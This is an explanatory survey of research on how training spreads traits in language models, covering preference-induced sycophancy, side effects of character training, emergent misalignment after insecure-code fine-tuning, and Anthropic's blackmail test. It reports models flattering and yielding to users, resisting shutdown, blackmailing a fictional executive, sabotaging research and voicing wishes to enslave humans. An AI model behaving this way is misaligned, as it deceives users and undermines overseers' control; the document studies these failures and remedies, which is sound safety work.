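Preference training reduced sycophancy in Tülu-3 but increased it in OLMo-2. Which models wrote the training answers may help explain such differences. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studied the newer OLMo-3-7B. Blank, Ying and colleagues asked the model 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." The model switched to a wrong answer in 12% of cases after SFT and in 32% after preference training.

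This has no obvious source in the preference data. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the preferred and rejected answers both did what the user asked. A judge model found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. So the explanation in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, that training rewards agreement because the preferred answers contain more of it, doesn't seem to apply here.

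The difference lay in who wrote the answers. For about half of the data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, had written every preferred answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, every rejected answer. The large model gives way to objections in 13.6% of cases and the tiny one in 0.6%. If p_C and p_R are the probabilities that the two models write a given answer y, the reward that best explains the preferences is log[p_C(y) / p_R(y)]. Putting this into the formula from the first section gives a best probability proportional to

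π₀(y|x) · [ p_C(y|x) / p_R(y|x) ]^(1/β)

Training therefore favours behaviour that is relatively more common in the preferred model, even if it is rare. This may be why OLMo-3 yielded to objections more than twice as often as Qwen3-32B. The formula doesn't explain why a difference between answers to ordinary prompts should carry over to objections, which hardly appear in the data.

To test the idea, Blank and colleagues trained 15 new versions of OLMo-3 on answers from other pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the results. Training OLMo-3 to prefer the large Qwen model's answers produced a model that gave way in over a third of cases, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers cut this to 0.6%. Six other training methods that contrast preferred and rejected answers raised sycophancy at least about as much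 as the standard method. SFT on the preferred answers alone had less than half the effect.

The ratio doesn't fully explain the results, however. Qwen3-14B gives way slightly less often than Qwen3-4B, but training OLMo-3 to prefer the 14B model's answers over the 4B model's nearly doubled the rate at which OLMo-3 gave way, to 25%. Training it on the reverse preference nearly halved the rate, to 7%. Something else about a stronger model's answers probably matters too.

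Blank and colleagues filtered out the 60,000 examples that looked most responsible for the rise in sycophancy, but this had little effect. A random 75,000 examples were enough to produce the full rise, so the signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset. Blank and colleagues suggest choosing preferred and rejected answers from models with similar rates of sycophancy, which in practice requires a large pool of models.

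A table in their appendix also has the most direct evidence on whether suppressing one form of sycophancy suppresses another. It compares objections that only reject the model's answer with objections that name a wrong alternative.

| Version of OLMo-3-7B | Gives way to a bare objection | Gives way when the user names a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% |
| After the official preference training | 31.6% | 96.7% |
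| Qwen3-0.6B's answers preferred to Qwen3-32B's | 0.6% | 81.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B's answers preferred to Qwen3-4B's | 0.5% | 44.3% |

Swapping the labels nearly eliminated one form of sycophancy, but the model still accepted a named wrong answer about four times in five. Using Qwen3-4B as the rejected model reduced both forms more, though accepting the named wrong answer remained common. Preferring a tiny model's answers isn't a practical remedy. Both versions scored about 40% on the full MMLU test, down from 56%, partly because many of their answers ran past the length limit.

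### Rewarding several behaviours at once

A developer could instead try to reward the behaviours that make up resistance to sycophancy. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) built a reward with five terms. Their training data covered mathematics, physics, politics and other matters of opinion. For each question they wrote two opposing sets of evidence, then added a user who asserted one side with increasing authority. For instance, the user might be a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate who is certain that universal basic income reduces poverty, while the evidence supplied with the question suggests that it doesn't.

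The researchers first recorded the model's answer to each set of evidence without any pressure. During RL, a small classifier compared each new answer with this baseline, judging whether one text supported or contradicted the other. The table gives the five terms and the effect of leaving each one out of Llama-3.1 8B's training. All scores use the researchers' own scales.

| Term | What it controls | Effect of leaving it out |
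|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | Rewards answers that don't contradict the baseline | Shift between low and high pressure rises from 0.03 to 0.15 |
| Context fidelity | Rewards answers that the baseline supports | Context score falls from 0.18 to 0.09 |
| Position consistency | Rewards taking the side of the evidence when the user is on the other side | Difference between answers to opposing evidence falls from 0.42 to 0.24 |
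| Agreement penalty | Penalises hedging and endorsing the user's opinion | Agreement score rises from 0 to 0.29 |
| Factual correctness | Anchors answers in mathematics and physics | Context score falls from 0.18 to 0.15 |

The baseline changes with the evidence, so a model can't earn the full reward by always keeping its original answer. Most of the reward terms seem to control something separate, since leaving one out mainly harmed one score. But factual correctness uses the same formula as context fidelity, so it only gives that term more weight on factual questions. The context score is also hard to interpret, because when the researchers checked it with made-up answers, those that always agreed with the user scored highest.

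The better evidence comes from SycophancyEval, an existing test with forms of pressure absent from the training. In one part, the user hints at a wrong answer while asking the question. Across five models, the rate of sycophantic answers fell by 16 or 17 percentage points, for example from 71.5% to 55% in Llama-3.1. This is the strongest evidence of generalisation, because the models were trained on claims of authority, not on factual questions with a hint. But all five models still followed the hint more than half the time. Both kinds of pressure also arrive with the question, so the training may reduce sycophancy under similar pressure but not when the user objects later.

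The same training lowered sycophancy by at most 4 percentage points when the user asked "Are you sure?", but the untrained models gave way in only 0% to 6% of cases, and Llama-3.1 never did. Blank and colleagues found that the same Llama model gave way 45% of the time across their 11 objections, so this part of the test is probably too mild to show much.

The benefits of training did not extend to some other forms of pressure. Training didn't help when users stressed how much they had invested in an opinion. Mohsin and colleagues also report no improvement in moral sycophancy or in accepting a user's framing of a question. To avoid either, a model has to challenge the user's premise.

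### When a model stops accepting corrections

So far, every changed answer has counted against the model, but users are sometimes right. Suppose a user asks whether 1900 was a leap year, and the model correctly says no. If the user replies, "I don't think that's right. 1900 divides by four," the model should keep its answer and explain that a year ending in 00 must divide by 400 to be a leap year.

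Suppose the model had said yes. The user replies, "I don't think that's right. Years ending in 00 have to divide by 400." This time the model should change its answer. Both objections open with the same words and give a reason, so the model can't handle both correctly by always standing firm or by yielding to any reason. It has to check whether the reason is true and settles the question.

When a user objects to an answer without giving a reason, the right response depends on how sure the model was. Suppose users object to wrong answers three times as often as to right ones. A model that was 90% sure should then be 75% sure after an objection, and keep its answer. One that was 60% sure should drop to 33%, and reconsider. So a good constraint would still let a model change its answer after a bare objection, depending on how sure it was. Most of the post-trained models tested by Yao and colleagues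 did poorly at this when the user named an alternative answer.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested whether training against sycophancy damages a model's ability to update its answers rationally. They used four question sets and four open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. When the model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?" When the first answer was wrong, the model received a passage supporting the right answer, either as a reference note or as the user's own claim. A good model should change its answer rarely in the first case and usually in the second.

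The researchers then used preference training to teach the models to keep correct answers under pressure. The worst case was Llama-3.1 on EX-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. The model gave way to pressure 33 points less often, but its rate of correcting its own mistakes fell by more, dropping 54 points when it was given a reference note and 49 points when the evidence came from the user.

This was an extreme result. The training reduced yielding on all four question sets for three of the models. In 9 of these 12 cases, at least one measure of updating got worse, sometimes by only one to three points. On PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, Llama-3.1 improved on every measure. The fourth model, Qwen3, rarely yielded before the training, and the training made it yield more.

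Training on both goals together worked better, but not reliably. In the EX-FEVER case, Llama-3.1 still gave way 26 points less often, and its updating improved slightly. Across all models and question sets, 7 of 16 cases failed to improve on both goals. Mohsin and colleagues also rewarded resistance and attention to evidence together, but they supplied the evidence with the question, so their results don't show whether a model would accept a correction after answering.

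Ma and colleagues think the two behaviours are hard to separate because they rely on some of the same parts of the model. On one question set, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons that contributed most to each behaviour were the same for both. The researchers also calculated a direction in the model's activations for each behaviour, using the averaging described in the first section. The cosine between the two directions was about 0.6, where 1 would mean identical and 0 unrelated. Steering a model away from one behaviour therefore tends to steer it away from the other.

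Their proposed remedy is to remove the shared part before steering. From the direction for yielding, v_y, they subtract its projection onto the direction for updating, v_u:

v_y − [ (v_y · v_u) / (v_u · v_u) ] · v_u

The yielding and updating directions have a cosine of 0.6, so removing the updating component from the yielding direction leaves 80% of its length, which is still enough to steer with. The yielding component was likewise removed from the updating direction. On TruthfulQA, the only question set tried, 10 of 36 settings then improved updating without increasing yielding, up from 5.

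The gains were small and depended on the model. In its best setting, Llama-3.1 gave way 9 points less often, and its updating improved by 4.5 points when the evidence was a reference note and by 1.5 points when it was a user's claim. Gemma did best without the subtraction, and Qwen3 gave way as often as before. Ma and colleagues call the method preliminary, and their test doesn't cover the harder leap-year case, where a user gives a bad reason. All of their evidence supported the right answer, so a model that accepted every passage would have scored perfectly on updating.

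## How far does training one trait change unrelated traits, and why?

Yielding to a hint and yielding to an objection are forms of the same problem, so it makes sense that training against one sometimes affects the other. But training can also change traits that seem unrelated to the target. Most of these side effects are modest. In a survey of 24 traits, the typical side effect was about a quarter as large as the intended change. In the worst cases, models trained only to write insecure code have praised Nazi ideology and given violent advice.

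### What else changes along with a model's character?

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published an open method of character training, together with the trained models. They took three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and trained each to show 11 characters, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and misaligned ones. For each character they wrote a constitution of about ten statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model answered prompts with the constitution as its system prompt, the small model answered the same prompts without it, and preference training made the small model favour the larger model's in-character answers. The small model then wrote 12,000 descriptions of itself and conversations with itself, and SFT on these texts strengthened the character.

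To find out which traits had changed, the researchers told each model to choose one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", and answer in that style without revealing its choice. A judge model then inferred the choice from the answer. From 25,000 answers covering about 150 traits, the researchers calculated an Elo rating for each trait, using the chess system that rates players by whom they beat. Models trained to be loving chose gentle traits more often and arrogant ones less often, although the constitution described only the behaviour to encourage. Models trained to be misaligned became more argumentative and less remorseful.

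Some of this follows from what the words mean, since a gentle answer can hardly be arrogant. But training the three models to be loving also made them much more alike across the whole list of traits. The average rank correlation between their trait ratings rose from 0.44 to 0.87, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. A short description of one character seems to have determined how the models ranked many traits it didn't mention.

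Maiya and colleagues report notable losses on standard tests only for the misaligned character, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, also fell from 54.7% to 47.4% after loving training. That drop is close to the one on the same questions in the warmth experiment. Qwen's score fell almost as far, to 47.9%, after training for a "flourishing" character that tells hard truths, so warmth can't be the whole explanation. After loving training, Llama's score fell by less than a point and Gemma's rose by almost three.

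### Scoring every character on every other

*Side Effects of Character Training*, an anonymous preprint, scored the Qwen version of each of these characters on all 11 constitutions. This gives an 11-by-11 matrix, with a column for each trained character and a row for each constitution.

For each row, two models answer the same moral dilemma. In one dilemma, an AI that runs a city's traffic must decide whether to hide its growing abilities from officials. A third model reads that row's constitution and picks the answer that fits it better, without being told which models wrote the answers. The answering and judging models all come from the same group: the 11 trained models, the original Qwen model, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

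A statistical model then estimates T_ij, the share of judge i's trust that goes to model j. The final scores t satisfy

t_j = Σ_i t_i · T_ij

so a model scores well if high-scoring judges favour it. With N models in the group, the score becomes an Elo rating through 1500 + 400 · log₁₀(N · t_j), and each cell shows the trained model's rating minus the original model's. A gain of 156 points means that the trained model's score is 10^(156/400), or about 2.5 times, the original's.

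Training raised the target trait's score by an average of 156 points. The largest gain was 241, for sycophancy, and the smallest was 15, for goodness. According to the preprint, goodness had little room to improve because Qwen's developer had already trained the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Training for any of the other ten characters lowered the goodness score, which had plenty of room to fall.

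Even training a model to be loving lowered its goodness score. The goodness constitution is probably the same character that Maiya and colleagues call flourishing. The judges' comments show that it rewards directness and clear positions, so an answer that softens a hard truth could be more loving but less "good". The one-star cake example shows the same conflict between kindness and information.

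The strangest result is that training a model to be sarcastic raised its misalignment score by 140 points, more than the 115 gained by the model trained to be misaligned. The misaligned model also gained 52 points on sarcasm. In a separate test, three larger Qwen models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical, sporting or financial advice also became more sarcastic.

There are two reasons not to conclude that sarcasm training is worse than misalignment training. First, the misalignment constitution includes a quiet pleasure in causing discomfort, and a mocking answer to a moral dilemma can easily seem to show this trait, whether or not the model would do any harm. Second, the scoring method gives the most weight to judges that score highly on the constitution in question. For the misalignment constitution, those judges are the most misaligned models, which the preprint acknowledges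 may not be good judges of anything.

### The same characters set by prompt

The preprint also reports the same exercise with the original Qwen model, using each constitution as a system prompt. Prompting easily produced humour, nonchalance, poetry and sarcasm, but not the mathematical character, which lost 26 points with prompting and gained 223 with training.

Several prompts, including the one for misalignment, raised goodness because Qwen declined the role and gave principled answers. The link between sarcasm and misalignment also disappeared. Judges treated the prompted sarcasm, with its exaggerated irony and mock enthusiasm, as a performance, but they found quiet malice in the trained model's answers. Overall, though, the preprint describes the side effects of prompting as somewhat stronger than those of training.

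The preprint then combined three trained characters with three prompts. Of the variation that training or prompting explained on its own, training accounted for 95% in loving scores but only 43% in misalignment scores. A loving prompt undid most of the misaligned model's behaviour, while a misaligned prompt had little effect on the loving model. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single 7-billion-weight model that its developer had already trained to behave well. More generally, Maiya and colleagues found that trained characters were more likely than prompted ones to persist when users told the model to stop role-playing. Prompted characters often gave way to the ordinary assistant.

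Another weakness of the matrix is that all its scores come from moral dilemmas about AI. These offer few occasions for poetry or mathematics, so the rows for those traits may be weak evidence about ordinary conversation.

### Can developers predict the side effects?

Hunter and colleagues studied 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism, power-seeking and claiming to be sentient, in Qwen3.5-9B, its base model and Nvidia's much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. They produced each trait in up to four ways: a system prompt, eight example answers in the prompt, SFT on 50 example answers, and RL. The methods that worked best on the target trait tended to have larger side effects.

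The researchers then looked for ways to predict the side effects of SFT. The table gives the rank correlation between each kind of prediction and the observed side effects.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the SFT side effects |
|---|---|
| Same SFT on the other two models | 0.71 |
| System prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
| Average side effect of SFT for other traits | 0.58 |
| RL for the same trait | 0.42 |
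| Forecast by Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 |
| SFT on data meant to teach nothing in particular | 0.34 |
| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| Forecast by the model itself | 0.24 |
| Side effect in the opposite direction | 0.18 |

The best way to predict side effects is to train another model on the same data and measure how its other traits change, but even this leaves about half of the variation in ranks unexplained. Using a system prompt to produce the trait takes far less compute and predicts side effects fairly well, so a developer could try one before any training. It would miss some side effects, though. In the 11-by-11 matrix, prompting for sarcasm showed no sign of the link to misalignment.

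With SFT, the effect of training trait A on trait B is a poor predictor of the effect of training B on A, as the low figure in the last row shows. So a developer who wants to avoid training for harmless traits that also make a model spiteful can't identify them by training a model to be spiteful and seeing which harmless traits rise. This works better with RL, where the figure is 0.56.

Intuitions from human psychology are also unreliable. Cooperative people tend to be agreeable and caring, but SFT for cooperation made models less agreeable and less caring about the user. It also made them more compliant with harmful requests, by 0.84 on the researchers' standardised log-odds scale. Training models to claim sentience raised self-preservation by 1.10, and training them to follow rule-based ethics raised it by 0.57. All these effects are averages over the three models, and each effect on harmful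 traits was in the same direction in all three.

### Changes that every training run shares

In the table, the average side effect of training for other traits predicts the side effects of training for a target trait as well as a system prompt does, although the average contains no information about the target. Hunter and colleagues call this average drift. If nearly every training run makes a model less caring, a run aimed at risk-taking probably will too.

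In Qwen3.5-9B, the typical run made the model care less about the user (−0.99), claim sentience more readily (+0.72) and comply with more harmful requests (+0.56). Across the 24 traits, this drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the released model and its base model, and still 0.72 after the researchers allowed for a general pull towards the middle of the scale. Fine-tuning for almost anything seemed to undo part of the post-training that had turned the base model into an assistant.

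Some of the extra compliance after cooperation training is probably drift rather than an effect of teaching cooperation, since the average run increased compliance too. Drift isn't just the effect of more training, because SFT on data meant to teach no particular trait moved Qwen3.5-9B in the same directions but less far, by −0.34, +0.15 and +0.15 on the same three traits. The 24 sets of trait examples may have had something else in common that added to the drift.

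One possible explanation is the model that wrote the training answers. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 8B on answers from three other models. Training on Qwen3-8B's answers shifted Llama's traits towards Qwen3-8B's own, with a correlation of 0.90. For GPT-4.1-mini the correlation was 0.71, and for a Nemotron model it was no better than chance. Blank and colleagues found something similar for sycophancy.

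Each combination of trait, method and model was run only once, and one judge model gave all the scores, although a second judge mostly agreed with it. The example answers also show traits other than the target one, as in the Spanish capitals example. If cooperative answers also happen to be compliant, whether the extra compliance counts as spillover is partly a matter of definition.

People who read training data often fail to predict how it will change a model's behaviour. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, collected 6,575 small datasets that cause behaviours such as resisting shutdown or encouraging drunk driving. Many of them look like ordinary training data. In 63% of cases, machine learning researchers who read a sample and chose from eight possible behaviours picked one that the data caused. Random guesses would have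 been right half the time, because most datasets cause several of the behaviours. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 86%, though much of its advantage came from often answering "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets caused.

Ye and colleagues found these datasets by testing them on a very small model, and 72% of them had the same effect on all five other models they tried. This agrees with the first row of the table. Side effects depend heavily on the data, so they tend to carry over from one model to another. But many of the effects were small, and some didn't recur when they repeated the training. Ye and colleagues also cite Anthropic's discovery that a dataset for teaching business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7, a released model, more dishonest.

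### The insecure-code experiment

The best-known case of harmful spread comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), in which Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The answers consisted only of code, with no warning or explanation of the flaw. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected.

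The researchers then asked eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, for example by claiming that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never did. The newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time after the same training. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

Three comparisons help narrow down the cause. Models trained on secure code didn't become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code wasn't enough by itself. Models trained to comply with harmful requests didn't become broadly misaligned either. The most informative comparison used the same insecure code but had the user ask for it, for instance to teach a security class, and this didn't produce the effect either. The misalignment apparently came from what the flawed code implied about the assistant rather than from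 the code itself, since hiding a flaw betrays a user who wants working code, but there is no betrayal when the user asked for the flaw.

Models trained on insecure code still refused most openly harmful requests, so a developer who tested only refusals could conclude that the model was safe.

Later experiments found that training on number sequences can also cause misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to continue number sequences, using continuations from a model instructed to be evil. The sequences often included numbers such as 666 and 911, and the trained model became misaligned, especially when the test questions had the same format as the training prompts. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports a similar experiment with filtered sequences. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code, had it write number sequences,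 and removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

### How common is emergent misalignment?

The eight questions exaggerate the rate, because the researchers picked them afterwards as interesting examples. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the rate was 6% on the 48 questions chosen before the original experiment, compared with 20% on the eight. They also wrote a larger test of 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 completed this with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but after training on insecure code it wrote about tracking the person down with a gun.

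Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as misaligned only if training on insecure code made it significantly worse than training on secure code did. This excludes damage that any fine-tuning might cause. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models with between 4 and 671 billion weights, twice each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion weights, and Qwen3-235B became misaligned both times. Three others became misaligned once. Severity correlated with model size (0.67), but this depended mainly on the models above 200 billion weights.

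But insecure code was an unusually weak trigger for misalignment in open models. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, all of them became misaligned on the same test. This is partly because the test includes questions about harm and human safety, which are close to what the training taught.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tried to separate the two. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets and scored eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, leaving out test questions from the same domain as the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before training and r′ the rate after it, their measure is

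Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Δ is the increase in the rate of misbehaviour after training, as a fraction of the largest increase possible. If a model's rate of deception rises from 60% to 76%, Δ is 0.4, because the rate rose by 16 of a possible 40 percentage points.

Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, Δ ranged from 0.57 for Mistral's small Ministral-3-14B to almost zero for Qwen3.8-27B. Ministral's scores on tests of ability also fell by nearly seven points, so some of its bad answers may be due to incompetence. The fine-tuning method reached only part of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture, which may explain its low Δ.

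Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, which is compatible with Schreiber and Goldstein's earlier replication for insecure code but not for text. The largest model in the newer test had 70 billion weights, well below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects, and the models trained on insecure code gave essentially no misaligned answers to the original eight questions. With medical advice, Schreiber and Goldstein found an even stronger link with size, at 0.90, whereas in the newer test a 14-billion-weight model was the worst affected.

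The newer test also found harm that the eight original questions missed. Models trained on insecure code scored zero on those questions, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the original questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. So "emergent misalignment" covers several patterns of bad behaviour, and two models with the same overall rate can need different safeguards.

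### Did the model take on a different persona?

According to one explanation, a language model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character, and post-training makes it act mostly like a helpful one. Fine-tuning on treacherous answers then shifts the balance towards a malicious one, which affects every topic. The idea has a simple mathematical form. For each training example,

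odds of malicious to helpful after = odds before × P(answer | malicious) / P(answer | helpful)

Suppose that a malicious assistant hides a flaw in its code half the time and a helpful one makes such a mistake 5% of the time (these numbers are invented). Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by ten. If the user has asked for flawed code, both assistants would supply it, so the odds hardly change. This matches the result of the comparison in which users requested the insecure code.

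Taken literally, the formula predicts far too large an effect. Six examples would multiply the odds by a million, yet GPT-4o still answered normally most of the time after 6,000. Gradually adjusting a model's weights differs from weighing evidence, and the model must also have learned something narrower about code.

Researchers have looked for such characters inside models. In 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI searched models' activations for directions corresponding to personas and examined which became stronger in misaligned models. The same year, Chen and colleagues produced "persona vectors", which are directions like the politeness direction described in the first section, but calculated from a written description of a trait. Maiya and colleagues note that researchers can use such vectors to monitor a trait and to steer it. If changing a single direction can increase or reduce broad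 misalignment, that is good evidence for a shared internal cause, though not proof that the cause resembles a human character.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, trained Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B on the same user questions about health, careers and car maintenance, paired with either wrong answers or answers from a model instructed to be evil. Training on the wrong answers produced almost no misalignment but lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Training on the evil answers produced much more misalignment and didn't lower MMLU scores.

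This shows that bad character can spread without any loss of knowledge. It is weaker evidence about why insecure code has its effect, because the evil answers were openly malicious and the model only had to copy that malice to new topics. The researchers also defined misalignment strictly, as intending to harm or control people or promoting illegal or unethical acts, so bad advice alone did not count. That may be why wrong advice looked harmless in their experiment and harmful in others.

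The varied patterns found by Domingues and colleagues are hard to explain with a single evil persona. Several personas would explain them better, and Wang and colleagues had already observed that training on insecure code leads to more controlling behaviour, while training on wrong advice leads to more harmful recommendations. But a theory that can add a persona for each new result becomes hard to refute.

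### Is the broad lesson easier to learn?

A second explanation is that the broad rule is simpler. A model trained to "give harmful answers about investments and stay honest about everything else" must recognise which questions are about investments, while "give harmful answers" requires no such distinction. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that the broad solution is more efficient and stable, so training tends to find it first.

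In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to steer Qwen2.5-32B towards a narrower solution. They trained it on risky financial advice in many separate runs, varying how the size of the adjustments to the model rose and fell during training. If a narrow solution were easy to find, some run should have fitted the financial data equally well with less misalignment elsewhere, but none did by a meaningful margin. Misalignment depended mainly on how closely the model had fitted the training data. This supports the theory but doesn't prove it, since they tried only one dataset and one type of change to the training.

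Training also moved the models' activations for unrelated test questions in much the same direction as those for the training questions. This suggests a general shift in how the models respond to any prompt, which fits both a change of persona and a broad rule that is easy to learn. The two explanations may describe the same change, if a persona is what makes the broad rule easy to learn.

### Overtraining and the loss of earlier training

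Schreiber and Goldstein offer a third explanation, that misalignment comes from continuing to train a model after it has learned the task. They saved copies of each model during training and found that most models had nearly mastered writing insecure code before misalignment appeared. Models that were better aligned at the start also lost more alignment, which suggests that the extra training erodes the effects of post-training. This resembles Qwen3.5-9B's drift towards its base model.

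Erosion of post-training probably contributes, but it can't explain everything. Training on secure code should erode post-training as much as training on insecure code does, yet the effect differs between the two. Domingues and colleagues also trained on good answers to the same prompts for 12 of their 13 datasets and found almost no shift. Betley and colleagues produced misalignment by training a base model on insecure code, and a base model has no post-training to erode.

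Zhang and colleagues compared the scores of misaligned models and base models question by question. The scores were only weakly related, with an average correlation of about 0.3, so misalignment is not just a return to the base model's behaviour.

One result fits none of these explanations neatly. Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers that people had written to chemistry questions on a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, as expected, but the most upvoted answers also caused it, to a lesser degree. Good chemistry answers don't imply malice, and becoming harmful doesn't make them easier to imitate. The most likely cause seems to be a general loss of assistant behaviour, with the bad answers having some additional effect.

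Domingues and colleagues say the cause is still contested because researchers have supported each explanation with different data, models and tests, so the explanations can't be compared directly. Ye and colleagues mention another possibility, that the effect is ordinary learning from data and needs no special theory. The insecure-code comparisons are strong evidence that implied intent matters. Researchers don't know how much of the remaining effect comes from personas, easy broad rules or erosion.

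### Stopping early

If a model learns its task before it becomes misaligned, a developer can stop training between those two points. For each of the seven training runs on open models that produced misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last saved copy that was not significantly more misaligned than its counterpart trained on secure code. In five runs, this copy had at least 90% of the skill at writing insecure code, and in the other two it had 75% and 87%.

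OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't give customers copies from partway through training, so for GPT-4o the researchers reduced the learning rate to 3% of its usual value. The model kept 97.7% of its skill, and 76.5% of the misalignment disappeared.

Betley and colleagues doubted that early stopping would help, because their models kept improving at insecure code after misalignment appeared. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment grew as the model fitted its data more closely, which also seems to count against early stopping. The findings can be reconciled if the last stage of training mostly makes the model more certain of answers it already gives. Its fit to the data and its misalignment would then increase, while its success rate at the task would hardly change.

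Early stopping failed when models were trained to give reckless medical advice. Misalignment appeared after about 39% of the learning, and no run could be stopped early enough to avoid it and still keep 90% of the skill. Giving reckless medical advice already shows a willingness to put people at risk, so the misalignment test measured something close to the trait being trained. Loss of truthfulness was easier to separate from that trait, and early stopping prevented it in four of six cases.

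A result of "not significantly worse" can mean that the test was too small to detect a difference. The developer also has to know which side effect to test for, and the researchers who tried to predict side effects from the data did little better than chance.

### Steering during training

A developer can also restrict what training changes inside the model, instead of shortening the training. Suppose a direction in the activations, called a persona vector, corresponds to malice. If the developer removes this direction during training, the model can't reduce its errors by becoming more malicious and has to fit the examples another way. The developer can also do the opposite and add the direction during training, then stop adding it afterwards. The added direction already makes the bad answers likely, so fitting the examples requires less change to the weights.

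Casademunt and colleagues tested the first approach in 2025, calling it concept ablation fine-tuning. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, it reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models and balanced skill and alignment better than early stopping does. It also takes more work, because someone has to use a specially trained tool to separate each model's activations into features, then read through the features and decide which are harmful. Customers who fine-tune a model through a company's service can't use the method because they can't see the model's activations.

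### Naming the bad behaviour in the prompt

Inoculation prompting kept a model from learning to answer in Spanish in the first section's example, and it needs no access to the model's internals. To inoculate against emergent misalignment, a developer puts an instruction to misbehave at the start of every training example that contains bad behaviour. The model is then following an instruction when it writes insecure code, so training has less to change. When the developer removes the instruction after training, most of the bad behaviour should disappear.

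This works on the same principle as the comparison where users requested insecure code. In the persona formula, the instruction brings the ratio of probabilities close to one, because even a helpful assistant might write flawed code when told to. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the instruction cut emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3% in Tan and colleagues' experiments.

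In the running example, a developer whose warm training answers included some flattery could add an instruction to those examples telling the model to flatter the user. In principle, the model would then learn to be warm in general but to flatter only when instructed. If the instruction also asked for warmth, it would suppress warmth too.

Schreiber and Goldstein note that suitable prompts can bring back much of the unwanted behaviour in an inoculated model. Domingues and colleagues cite evidence of the same weakness in some other remedies, after which models pass the usual tests but misbehave when a prompt resembles their training data.

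## When does training on good behaviour carry over to new situations?

Training on 6,000 examples of insecure code can make a model broadly malicious, and training on good examples can sometimes improve behaviour just as broadly. In experiments at Anthropic, training a model on a small set of answers that explained why an action was right improved its behaviour in situations that looked quite different from the training examples. A much larger set that imitated the test situation improved the test score but little else. Groups that tried related methods on other models had mixed results.

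### The blackmail test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic corrected a failure in its Claude 4 models. The failure appeared in a test where a model reads and answers a fictional company's email. In one version, the model has the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the emails that a man named Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. It can accept the shutdown or threaten to expose him. Models from several developers sometimes chose blackmail. Two similar tests give the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

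Claude 4's training in good conduct was mostly ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools on its own. Kutasov and colleagues think the model filled this gap with expectations from its original training text, including science fiction about rogue AIs. When they tested this by renaming the AI in the research-sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often than it did as "Claude", so its good conduct seems to have been partly tied to the Claude character. Accidental rewards for bad behaviour are a less likely cause of the misbehaviour, because it fell during RL even in a model that had none of the new training.

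### Showing the right answer and explaining it

The researchers first tried training on situations like those in the tests. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI declined to use them. Training Sonnet 4 on these transcripts lowered its average rate of misbehaviour on the three tests only from 22% to 15%.

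They then had Claude answer similar scenarios with a system prompt that asked it to think carefully about its role, oppose deception and admit uncertainty. They removed this prompt before training. The new answers reached the same decisions but spent more time on the ethics. In one original answer, the model had mostly analysed how a rival AI's hasty inspections threatened its goals, then briefly declined to sabotage the rival. Training on the new answers cut the rate to about 3%, and nearly tripling the data cut it to about 1%.

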